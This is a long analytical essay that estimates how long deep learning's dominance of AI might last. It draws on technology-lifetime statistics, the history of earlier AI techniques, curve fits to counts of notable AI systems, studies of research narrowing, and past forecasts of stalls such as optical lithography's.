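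Bringing the shares into line with Gott's formula would take about 21 forgotten paradigms at 2.25 years and two at 14 years, each ending within the four-year window. Historians could easily have overlooked two technologies, so the absence of any endings between years 14 and 18 is weak evidence that deep learning is safe.

Historians also set the boundaries between eras in hindsight. Perez, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2024), regards AI as part of the fifth revolution, the information revolution, which began with the microprocessor. She thinks AI may become its third leap, after the microprocessor and the spread of the internet in the 1990s. If later historians instead date a sixth revolution from AlexNet, the fifth will have lasted 41 years and ended in 2012. The list of completed lifetimes would then change without any new event, and someone living in 2012 could not have known from the record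 that the fifth revolution had ended.

Leaving out unfinished lifetimes causes the opposite error, because the longest-lived paradigms are the most likely to still be running. The four completed computing technologies lasted 19.5 years on average. Including integrated circuits at their present age raises the average to 29 years, and that average will keep rising until something replaces them. The four-year shares avoid this problem for integrated circuits and the information revolution, because both have already lasted longer than every window in the table.

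### Steps and plateaus within one technology

Even a paradigm with clear boundaries may not improve along a single S-curve. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law and similar trends as many overlapping S-curves, each produced by a different innovation. If that is right, a flattening curve may only mean that one innovation is near its limit and the next is on its way.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested whether smooth curves describe how technologies' performance changes over time. It covered 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries, with 804 technology-years of data collected using a method from a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis. It rated each technology each year by the best product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

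Their model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for a time, jumps, and then stays flat again. It draws the size of each jump and the length of each wait from gamma distributions, a flexible family of probability curves for positive quantities. Each technology has its own typical jump size and wait length, which the model estimates partly from that technology's history and partly from the other technologies.

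Without the adjustments for outside conditions, the expected length of the next wait is

K(c + S)/(Kn + b − 1)

where n is the number of waits so far, S is their total length, and K, b and c are constants estimated from the other technologies. A new technology has no history, so n and S are zero and the forecast is the typical wait elsewhere, Kc/(b − 1). As the history grows, the forecast approaches S/n, the technology's own average. A similar formula predicts the size of the next step.

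The adjustments account for conditions such as a technology's year of introduction and the number of technologies competing with it. Newer technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. Steps were smaller and waits longer when more technologies competed. Sood and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited money and researchers.

To compare forecasts, they held back each technology's last five years of data and predicted them with Step And Wait and eight other methods, including the exponential curve behind Moore's law and three S-shaped curves. Without the adjustments, the median error on a logarithmic scale was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 for the logistic curve and 0.45 for the exponential. Forecasting no change gave an error of 0.24, lower than that of any smooth curve. With the adjustments, the error for Step And Wait fell to 0.13, while the error for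 the best smooth curve was 0.30.

Step And Wait was the best method, or tied for best, on only 10 of the 25 technologies. The staircase pattern also comes partly from the measurements, because companies release products at intervals even when laboratory results improve steadily. And a five-year test is weak evidence about the shape of a technology's whole life, since progress could still level off over several decades. But the comparison is evidence against fitting an S-curve to recent data to forecast the next few years.

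Typical steps and waits varied widely between markets. The table below gives each step as a multiple of earlier performance, converted from the published logarithms. The published table appears to have swapped the printing and data-transfer labels, so this one labels those rows by the technologies they cover.

| Market | Technologies | Typical step multiplies performance by | Typical wait in years |
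|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 5 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 3.6 to 19.7 |
| Computer memory | 5 | 1.4 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 10.8 |
| Display monitors | 5 | 1.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Printers | 4 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
| Data transfer | 3 | 6 to 12 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| Car batteries | 3 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 2.6 to 7.6 |

For 16 of the 25 technologies, the typical wait between improvements was longer than four years, so four years without improvement would not have shown that most of these technologies had stalled. The typical wait was almost 20 years for incandescent lamps and little more than one year for magnetic storage. A plateau is informative only when compared with the technology's usual time between improvements, and a young technology has had little time to establish a pattern.

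Displacement can be just as hard to date. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray tubes after 1996 and by 2006 had to seek a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal monitors. Cathode-ray tubes were introduced in 1929, so they lasted 67 or 72 years, depending on whether 1996 or 2001 marks the end.

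Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending, so they could not tell whether a technology went without improvement because it had become harder to improve or because companies had stopped trying. This matters for deep learning, whose inputs have grown quickly throughout its era. A four-year plateau despite rapidly rising investment would be stronger evidence of falling returns than an equally long plateau in a neglected technology.

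## How long earlier approaches to AI lasted

Earlier AI techniques also rose and fell, and they resemble deep learning more closely than lamps or microchips do. A common summary is that AI changes its leading technique about once a decade. In January 2019 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos applied this rule to deep learning and concluded that its era might soon end.

### One technique per decade

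Domingos was commenting on a study for MIT Technology Review, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019). It tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper posted up to 18 November 2018 in the AI section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became less common and words such as "data" and "performance" became more common as researchers moved from hand-written rules to machine learning by the early 2000s. Neural networks became popular in the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning followed a few years later.

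The article then gives each decade a leading technique:

- late 1950s and 1960s: neural networks
- 1970s: symbolic approaches, which manipulate symbols according to rules of logic
- 1980s: knowledge-based systems, the family that includes expert systems
- 1990s: Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another
- 2000s: support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them
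- 2010s: neural networks again, as deep learning

Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different.

Deep learning still leads the field in late 2026. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, found that the number of papers with titles mentioning large language models at AAAI, a major AI conference, rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Reinforcement learning kept growing, but developers combined it with deep learning to train reasoning models.

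The forecast can still come true, because the decade has three years left. But if the rule means that each technique leads for ten years, deep learning should have lost its lead in 2022. The forecast was reasonable when Domingos made it, because deep learning was then 6.3 years old, counted from AlexNet, and Gott's formula gave it only a 44% chance of lasting until December 2026. The same formula now gives an 18% chance that the deep learning era will end before 2030.

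Hao's data give the decade rule little support. The archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, so its word counts cannot be used to test the rule's entries for the 1950s to the 1980s. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao reports steady competition between several methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, which is hard to reconcile with one technique dominating each decade. The data show two clear changes in the leading approach, first from rules to machine learning and then to neural networks. Neural networks are a form of machine learning, so machine learning has now led AI for roughly 25 years.

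Neural networks also appear twice on the list, so a technique that loses its lead can regain it. Domingos later presented a different kind of successor, Tensor Logic, in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast episode *Pedro Domingos* (2025). He says this programming language unifies deep learning with symbolic AI and with the statistical families that include Bayesian networks and support vector machines. If it succeeded, deep learning would become part of a larger approach, and forecasters could disagree about whether the deep learning era had ended.

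### Four techniques and how they lost their lead

Individual techniques are easier to date than the field as a whole. In speech recognition, a hidden Markov model treats an utterance as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of a sound, and finds the chain that best explains the recording. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM introduced these models in the mid-1970s, and they were the leading approach from the mid-1980s. Around 2012, deep networks took over matching audio to states. Many systems kept the Markov chain for several more years to handle timing, so the end date depends on which part of the system is counted.

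Statistical machine translation uses large collections of translated documents to estimate which phrases correspond, and picks the most probable translation. IBM researchers proposed the method around 1990. It was the leading approach to machine translation from the early 2000s until 2016, when Google began moving its translation service to neural networks.

In computer vision, engineers wrote procedures that described small patches of an image, for example by the directions of the edges in them. The best known, SIFT, dates from 1999. Such hand-designed features were the leading approach until 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by more than 10 percentage points.

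The dates below are approximate, especially those for when each technique took the lead.

| Technique | First version | Period in the lead | Years in the lead | Years from first version to loss of lead | How the lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Late 1960s | 1980–1989 | 9 | 20 | Stall |
| Hidden Markov models | Mid-1970s | 1985–2012 | 27 | 37 | Displacement by deep networks |
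| Statistical machine translation | 1990 | 2003–2016 | 13 | 26 | Displacement by deep networks |
| SIFT and similar image features | 1999 | 2004–2012 | 8 | 13 | Displacement by deep networks |

These four techniques led for about 14 years on average, with a range from 8 to 27 years. Deep learning has also led for about 14 years, counting from AlexNet. Only hidden Markov models led for longer than that, by about 13 years, and one case is too few for a forecast. Counting from each technique's first version leaves no case to forecast from, because none of the four lasted the 40 years that have passed since backpropagation became widely known.

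The table's four rows are also not fully independent evidence. Deep learning ended three of the leads, each in a different subfield, within about four years, so those endings are largely one event. If deep learning had arrived ten years later, all three techniques would probably have led for longer even though they were no better.

### The expert systems bust

Of the four approaches, only expert systems stalled. One cause was the difficulty of extracting rules from specialists. Another was the cost of upkeep, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The most famous commercial system, XCON, turned customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers into manufacturing configurations. It started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff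 to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford a staff that size, and many that had bought the software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to run it.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that some people doubted would work in practice, both led to impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close links to universities sold both in the same period. Relational databases became standard infrastructure for companies and remain so. A forecaster in 1983 who knew only how old the two technologies were and how they had started would have had little reason to expect relational databases to last so much longer.

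Expert systems stayed in use after the stall. Senator also counted titles at a conference for deployed AI applications, which began in 1989. The word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles that year and in 5 of 16 in 1994, before dropping to 1 of 17 in 1995. Over the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles at AAAI, the main research conference, so researchers had moved on several years before users did. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of Oracle and other databases.

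### Doubts about the AI winters

Many accounts divide AI's history into booms separated by two "winters", when funding and interest collapsed. The usual dates are 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and Senator follows roughly the same scheme. If the winters were real and marked the ends of paradigms, a forecaster could use their dates to work out how long AI's first two eras lasted.

Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. The usual account attributes it partly to the Lighthill Report of 1973, a critical review commissioned by a British research council. Haigh notes that SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial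 intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s. Haigh suspects that cuts in military funding hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the field's memoirs.

He accepts the later AI winter and thinks it lasted longer than the usual dates imply. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, and the rate was still falling.

AI winters are poor markers of when a paradigm ended, because interest in AI can differ from technical progress. Membership and word counts measure only interest, so they cannot rule out a technical stall in the 1970s, and Haigh himself writes that the methods of the period failed to deliver what their inventors had promised. During the later winter, interest in "AI" was low, but research on neural networks, the technique that later took over, continued to progress under names such as "machine learning" and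 "pattern recognition".

Without the first winter, there is less reason to split the years before 1990 into separate eras. The major textbooks of the 1970s and early 1980s dealt entirely with symbolic methods, and expert systems were a late form of symbolic AI, much as transformers are a later form of deep learning. Counted as one era, symbolic AI was the leading approach for more than 30 years, from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. The decade list divides the same period among three techniques.

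### A curve fitted to AI's history

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, estimated the lifetimes of AI's eras from data instead of from historians' judgement. They used a yearly count of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, added up so that each year's figure includes all earlier systems. They assumed that the total grows in waves and fitted a sum of logistic curves, as Burg and Ausubel did for chip density:

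L(t) = a_0 + Σ a_i / (1 + e^(−(t − m_i)/w_i))

where L(t) is the total by year t and a_0 is the starting value. Wave i eventually adds a_i systems, adds them fastest at its midpoint m_i, and takes longer the larger w_i is.

A logistic curve never quite starts or stops, so Jin and colleagues needed a rule for dating each wave. They calculated

σ = πw/√3

and counted the wave as running from 2σ before its midpoint to 2σ after it. For the third wave, which they identify with deep learning, the fit gave a midpoint of 2024.5 and a w of 4.33. That makes σ about 7.9 years, so the wave runs from 2009 to 2040. The same rule dates the first wave to 1950–1965 and the second to 1967–2020.

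By this rule, a wave begins when 2.6% of its systems have appeared and ends when 97.4% have. On the fitted curve, the rate of new systems falls gradually, to about 30% of its peak in 2035 and 10% in 2040. Jin and colleagues forecast that the wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another one. They also fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023, which gave a midpoint in late 2024 and an end in 2036.

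Both midpoints fall after the last data point. The yearly number of new systems was still rising when the data ended, and on the fitted curve only 42% of the third wave's systems had appeared, so the peak and the whole decline are extrapolations. A logistic curve is also symmetrical, so placing the midpoint near the present guarantees a forecast that the wave will last about as long again as it already has. AlexNet appeared in 2012, 14 years ago, and 14 more years lead to 2040, which is also the median that Lindy's law gives. The two forecasts don't independently support each other, because the curve's symmetry builds in much the same assumption as Lindy's law.

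Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula from research on financial bubbles in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. It fit the data about as well as their own model, explaining 99.95% of the variation in the total against 99.96%. The two also scored almost the same on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. A single exponential explained 94.5%, which they treat as strong evidence against exponential growth. But that test assumes one growth rate for the entire period since 1950, so it does not rule out exponential growth since 2010.

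Splitting the systems by who built them changes the dates considerably.

| Series | Second wave | Length of second wave | Midpoint of third wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 1967–2020 | 53 years | 2024.5 | 2009–2040 |
| Academia | 1975–1997 | 22 years | 2017.6 | 1998–2037 |
| Industry | 1950–2046 | 96 years | 2022.8 | 2012–2033 |
| Joint academic and industry teams | 1990–2003 | 13 years | 2021.7 | 2010–2033 |

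Estimates of the second wave's length range from 13 to 96 years, and in the industry series it lasts longer than the third wave. One reason is that the early waves include very few systems. The fitted ceilings are about 15 systems for the first wave and 63 for the second, compared with 1,665 for the third.

The third-wave estimates are also inconsistent with one another. If academia, industry and joint teams had all passed their peaks by late 2022, their combined output should have peaked by then too, but the fit to all systems puts the peak in mid-2024. The three separate ceilings add up to 1,192 systems, 473 fewer than the ceiling from the fit to all systems. The dataset's other categories, such as non-profit groups, are too small to make up the difference.

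### Notable systems since 2023

Enough time has passed to check the first years of the forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly counts from Epoch AI, the research group whose data also underlie the series Jin and colleagues appear to have used. The middle column below comes from their fitted parameters.

| Year | New systems implied by the fit | Notable models counted |
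|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 91 | 119 |
| 2024 | 95 | 98 |
| 2025 | 96 | 95 |

The match for 2024 and 2025 is close, and continued exponential growth would have matched less closely. The count for 2026 is still incomplete. Stanford HAI also reports that AI publications continued to grow, but this is only weak evidence for or against the fit to papers, because the peak in that fit comes only in late 2024.

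The counts depend on how Epoch AI chooses systems, and it keeps adding both old and new ones. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a system qualifies if it beat the best earlier results, was cited often, had more than a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost more than a million dollars to train. Citations and historical significance take years to build up, which lowers the counts for recent years and could make growth seem to level off. Rising training costs have the opposite effect because they bring more new systems over the million-dollar threshold.

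A larger problem is that the count gives every system the same weight, however capable it is. The number of notable models fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2025, while the best models became more capable and the computing power used to train them kept rising. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025. If a few companies concentrate their spending on fewer, larger models, the count can fall even if current returns do not.

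The fitted curve implies that the number of new notable systems will fall well below today's level, to about 70 in 2030 and about 30 in 2035. Whether this decline occurs will be the hardest test of the curve so far. Even if it does, forecasters will need a measure of capability to tell whether AI has stalled.

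## The time between one paradigm and its successor

If returns to deep learning fell sharply, the damage to AI progress would depend on the length of the transition gap, which is the time from when one paradigm stalls to when its successor restores the earlier rate of progress. This differs from the succession interval, the time from the start of one paradigm to the start of the next. AlexNet and the transformer appeared about five years apart, but there was no transition gap between them because deep networks were still improving quickly when the transformer arrived.

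Suppose researchers invent a successor in year I, need D years to develop it, and see the old paradigm stall in year S. The transition gap is

I + D − S

If deep learning stalled in 2030 and its successor, invented in 2028, took five years to develop, the gap would be three years. If development took only one year, the successor would be ready a year before the stall, and there would be no gap. A forecaster therefore can't predict the length of a gap from succession intervals alone.

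### Why recent advances look closer together

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's list of landmark discoveries begins with neural networks (1950s), followed by the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024). From 1967 onwards, the intervals are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which looks like rapid acceleration.

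The intervals between advances may seem to shrink because of how people remember history. In late 2026, the last four advances are about 16, 9, 4 and 2 years old, so each is roughly half as old as the one before it. Someone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones would list advances with similar spacing even if the pace had never changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that important advances arrived every three years from 1967, and that a writer listed all of those from the last decade but only one in seven of the earlier ones. The intervals on the list would drop from 21 years to three.

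Alexander's early entries are far enough apart for this effect to be large. Adding backpropagation (1986) splits the 43-year interval into 19 and 24 years. Adding long short-term memory, a 1997 network design for handling sequences, splits the 24 years into 11 and 13. The intervals still shorten, but much less steeply. If a later historian treated chatbots and reasoning models as refinements of the transformer, the sequence would instead be 43 years, 7 years and an unfinished interval of more than nine. Jin and colleagues fitted waves to counts of notable AI systems. Those waves start 17 and then 42 years apart, so by their dates the intervals grew longer.

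Alexander argues that the time between advances stays roughly constant rather than shrinking, because discoveries get harder to find while fields gain researchers, and these effects usually cancel. His list mixes advances of very different sizes, so it can't be used to test this claim or his view that AI's growing workforce will speed up progress.

### From invention to wide use

A new approach can exist for years before it has much impact. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, which Alexander calls the first commercially successful transformer-based project. The four older AI techniques in the previous section took 5 to 13 years, about ten on average, to go from a first version to leading their subfields. Neural networks trained with backpropagation took 26 years to get from wide recognition in 1986 to AlexNet.

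Reasoning models had a much shorter lag, about two years from chain-of-thought prompting to o1-preview. Developers could add the new training to models they already had, whereas they had to scale up the first transformers from small experiments.

Alexander thinks the next successor will also develop quickly. He says scaling up took most of the five years before ChatGPT, and AI companies have now done that. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

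His own list suggests that scaling was only part of the delay. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a separate landmark of 2022. Researchers also worked out the first well-known scaling laws for language models during those years. They were still learning how to train transformers and make them useful, and a successor might need similar discoveries. More computing power would speed up the experiments, but researchers would still have to work out which ones to run.

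Alexander's Lindy estimate gives a 25% chance that an advance as large as the transformer will appear within three years. If the lag between appearance and wide use is five years, there is a 25% chance of wide use within eight years, or within four years if the lag is one year. The gap could be shorter than these figures imply, partly because some of the lag has already passed for approaches that researchers have proposed.

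### The unsettled period after a breakthrough

*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) covers the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In the cycle it describes, a breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", when new designs compete with one another and with the old technology. One design then becomes dominant, and companies improve it in small steps until the next breakthrough.

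They predicted that the era of ferment would last longer when a breakthrough made existing skills obsolete than when it built on them. They also expected it to shorten over a series of breakthroughs that built on existing skills. They found that its length did depend on how the breakthrough affected those skills.

A dominant design takes years to identify. According to Masuda and Haruyama (2024), Anderson and Tushman required a design to win more than half of new sales or installations and hold that share for at least four years. By that test, an AI design that took a majority in 2027 could not qualify before 2031. Masuda and Haruyama studied office and classroom projectors, and say that patent records can predict when a dominant design will emerge. But they chose a mature product category, so they already knew that a dominant design had probably emerged.

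The glass results also depend on how the industry is defined. In *Float Glass Innovation in the Flat Glass Industry*, Uusitalo (2014) revisits an industry study behind the dominant-design model and warns against defining industries too broadly. According to Uusitalo, the float process was introduced in Britain in 1959. The Open University's *Product and process innovation* describes how Pilkington and other manufacturers refined it during the 1960s until it could compete with plate glass on quality and sheet glass on price. By the mid-1970s it had replaced both in Western Europe and North America. The transition took about 15 years, but a forecaster who studied only plate glass or only sheet glass might date it differently.

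Progress can be fast during a 15-year transition. Anderson and Tushman found that most of the technical progress in their three industries happened during eras of ferment, the periods between a breakthrough and the emergence of a dominant design, and that the original breakthrough never became the dominant design. If AI follows this pattern, the first version of deep learning's successor probably won't win, and several designs may compete for years while performance improves quickly. The period that matters for AI progress is the earlier one, after the old paradigm stalls and before the new one makes its first large gains.

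### Could the gap last only a few months?

Alexander expects a very short gap between paradigms. He argues that as long as larger language models keep giving better results, leading laboratories have little reason to risk money on alternatives. If scaling stopped working, the laboratories would go through "a few months of confusion" as they tried proposals they already had. Progress would then continue from the same level at the same rate.

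If he is right, a forecaster can extrapolate the present trend without knowing which technology will sustain it. A gap of six months would delay every later milestone by six months. The claim about the rate matters more, because if the successor improved at only half the old rate, a milestone five years away would take ten and a half years, including the gap.

The history of computing partly supports his view, since speed per dollar kept growing exponentially through Kurzweil's five technologies. But growth in chip density paused for at least three years between Burg and Ausubel's waves, so long trends can survive pauses much longer than a few months.

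In AI, deep networks displaced older methods in speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation by outperforming them, so the gaps there were probably close to zero. For the field as a whole, the record suggests a gap of more than ten years, since expert systems had stalled by 1989 and machine learning became the leading approach only by the early 2000s. This is an upper estimate, because statistical methods already led speech recognition before expert systems stalled, and nobody has a single measure of AI capability for those years.

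Alexander's argument also contains a tension. If laboratories avoid alternatives while language models are improving, those alternatives will be immature when the stall comes, and most of the development time D will fall after S. Laboratories would also need time to recognise the stall. Most of the technologies that Sood and colleagues studied improved far less often than AI companies release models, so these companies would probably notice a stall sooner, but a few disappointing models might not persuade them to abandon an approach that had worked for a decade.

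The gap is more likely to be short if some companies develop alternatives before they need them, and several are already doing so. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world, according to the news site Transformer. Several start-ups are working on world models or reinforcement learning.

### Evidence that research has narrowed

The gap would probably be longer if deep learning's success had drawn researchers away from its possible successors. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, using 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They point out that neural networks were a minority approach for decades before they came to dominate AI. If researchers all converge on the currently dominant approach, they may abandon the ideas needed to build the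 next one.

To measure attention, Lu and colleagues picked ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that were frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They then calculated how unevenly each year's papers were spread across those keywords, using the Gini coefficient. If n keywords appear in x_1, x_2, ..., x_n papers, sorted from fewest to most, the coefficient is

G = 2 Σ(i × x_i) / (n Σx_i) − (n + 1)/n

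The Gini coefficient is zero when every keyword is equally common and approaches one when a few keywords account for almost all occurrences. For example, four keywords that appear once each give zero, while counts of 1, 1, 1 and 7 give 0.45. In computer science the coefficient stayed flat until 2017, even after deep learning arrived in 2012, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

Researchers also moved into AI. Each year, Lu and colleagues labelled authors by the subfield in which they published most (AI, systems or theory), and they found 918,862 changes of label. About 54% of these were moves into AI, so moves in exceeded moves out by at least 70,000. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025.

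Their second measure treats each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It "dies" after three consecutive years without being stable, but can later become active again. The stock of active ideas is every noun that has ever been stable, minus those currently dead.

Lu and colleagues fitted this stock with a logistic curve for each of three periods: before AlexNet, from AlexNet to the transformer, and after the transformer. They allowed the stock to decline late in each period by multiplying the curve by

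e^(−r_d(t − t_d))

where t_d is the year the decline begins and r_d is its speed. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the stock later fell below that ceiling. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. They also see the stock starting to bend downwards after large language models took off in 2022, though they warn that this period is too short for a firm conclusion.

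The comparison between breakthroughs rests on little data. Lu and colleagues estimated six parameters separately for each period, but the years from 2012 to 2017 supply only about six yearly values, so the curve can fit them closely without revealing much about the underlying pattern. The definition of a dead idea also introduces a delay. A noun that was last stable in 2017 leaves the stock only in 2020, so a decline can reflect choices that researchers made several years earlier.

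New nouns are also an imperfect measure of new ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary word in computer science long before researchers built the transformer around it, so a count of new nouns could miss even a design that important. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with phrases and got similar results, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity by how much the words and technical terms in pairs of papers overlapped, using the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell at an almost constant rate. The decline began well before ChatGPT, and Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

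Both studies therefore find that computer science was narrowing before chatbots became popular. Lu and colleagues find a sharp break in 2017 and an accelerating loss of ideas, whereas Bekkerman and colleagues find a steady decline that has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues' data begin in 2015, too late to show whether 2017 was a turning point.

Some of the apparent narrowing may come from more uniform writing rather than narrower ideas. Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of the apparent loss of diversity in biomedical papers to standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions. They did not filter out such passages in computer science, where the share of papers following a common five-section template rose from 25% to 55% over the period.

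AI's growth can also make computer science look narrower even if AI itself stays just as varied. When AI's share of papers rises from 40% to 55%, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI rises from 16% to 30%. Variety within AI probably matters more for finding deep learning's successor than the balance between AI and other subfields. Encouragingly, Lu and colleagues report that AI has gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science.

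These measures don't track what AI systems can do. ChatGPT and reasoning models both appeared while the field was narrowing, so the concentration did not prevent rapid progress. It may even have helped, since many people were improving the same methods. But both advances extended the transformer, and Lu and colleagues are concerned about a successor that would have to come from elsewhere. The history of neural networks shows how long a change of approach can take. Hand-coded rules had displaced them by 1971, according to *Transformer*, and they did not become the dominant approach to AI until 2012, although slow computers also contributed to the delay.

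Narrowing could also make a successor harder to recognise. In 73,089 peer reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suspect that conferences are struggling to match papers with experts. They also simulated a policy that makes people who submit more papers review more, and found that accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the most prolific authors. The simulated reviewers gave much more weight to their own tastes than to quality, so the result illustrates a possible mechanism but not its strength in practice.

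Even so, Lu and colleagues agree with Alexander that the seeds of the next breakthrough are almost certainly already in the field. They doubt that the field's institutions will notice them in time.

### The candidates in 2026

World models are the most developed alternative to language models. They learn how the world works from images, video and other observations, and can predict the results of an action. Yann LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models that can plan at several levels, breaking a goal, such as entering a new market, into steps and then smaller steps. His JEPA design would supply the predictions, and a second system would take actions and learn from the results. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version built at Meta, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. Transformer reports that such planning currently works only on fairly short and specific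 tasks.

A second group of researchers wants systems to learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning, with little or no human-written training data. Today's reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, but only after training on a vast amount of human text. The main obstacle is how much experience such systems need. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, whereas Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 hours of supervised driving. Spare computing power can provide more simulated experience, but it can't speed up events in the real world. If a successor depended on real-world experience, Alexander's argument that companies have already scaled up would apply only in part.

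Some hybrid language models already mix attention with less demanding operations, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. These models change the transformer without replacing it. Neurosymbolic hybrids make a larger change by joining neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects the first AI with human-level general abilities to combine insights from deep learning with another approach.

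| Candidate | What would change | What developers could reuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Predicting the effects of actions instead of the next word | Deep networks, GPUs and much of today's expertise | Planning over long, varied tasks |
| Reinforcement learning from experience | Learning from trial and error instead of human text | Deep networks, GPUs and existing training methods | Getting enough experience |
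| Neurosymbolic systems | Adding explicit symbols and rules to neural networks | The neural part of the system | Obtaining and maintaining the rules |

Anderson and Tushman's results suggest that the unsettled period would be shorter if developers could reuse more of their existing skills. World models and reinforcement learning build on skills that AI companies already have. Neurosymbolic systems would need more new skills, and if people had to write the rules, these systems could have the kind of maintenance costs that hurt expert systems.

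LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever all doubt that larger language models will be enough, but only Marcus expects the successor to go beyond deep learning. Each has founded or leads a company built on an alternative, or has argued for one for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no stake in the answer.

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, both machine learning researchers, have a public bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will. Transformers still lead in late 2026, so he is likely to win. The result will be weak evidence about LeCun's prospects, because a JEPA system can be built from transformers, as V-JEPA 2 was. It also won't settle whether returns have fallen, since a technology that has stopped improving can keep its lead for years if nothing better is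 ready.

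## Past forecasts that a technology was about to stall

Past forecasts that a technology would stall show how well the methods used to make them work. Forecasters have reasoned from physical limits, extrapolated costs, gathered expert opinion and fitted curves. They have applied all four methods to deep learning or something similar. Domingos based his forecast that deep learning would lose its lead in the 2020s only on a count of decades.

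### Optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits with light, a process called optical lithography. A machine called an aligner projects a pattern through a template, or mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Aligners are judged mainly by the smallest feature they can print, because smaller circuits run faster and cooler. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Rebecca Henderson (1994) reconstructed the industry's history from more than 100 interviews and records of its development projects between 1962 and 1986. She found that experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, though it still dominated the industry when she wrote.

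The experts based their predictions on a formula from optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Here resolution is the size of the smallest image the aligner can focus, so lower is better. Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the lens, the resist and the rest of the process.

In the late 1970s, experts put k₁ at about 1.0 and the largest practical numerical aperture at 0.167. Aligners used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, which gave features of 2.6 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Experts doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be usable, so they put the limit at 1.44 microns. They expected aligners that used X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

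They ruled out larger lenses because of depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

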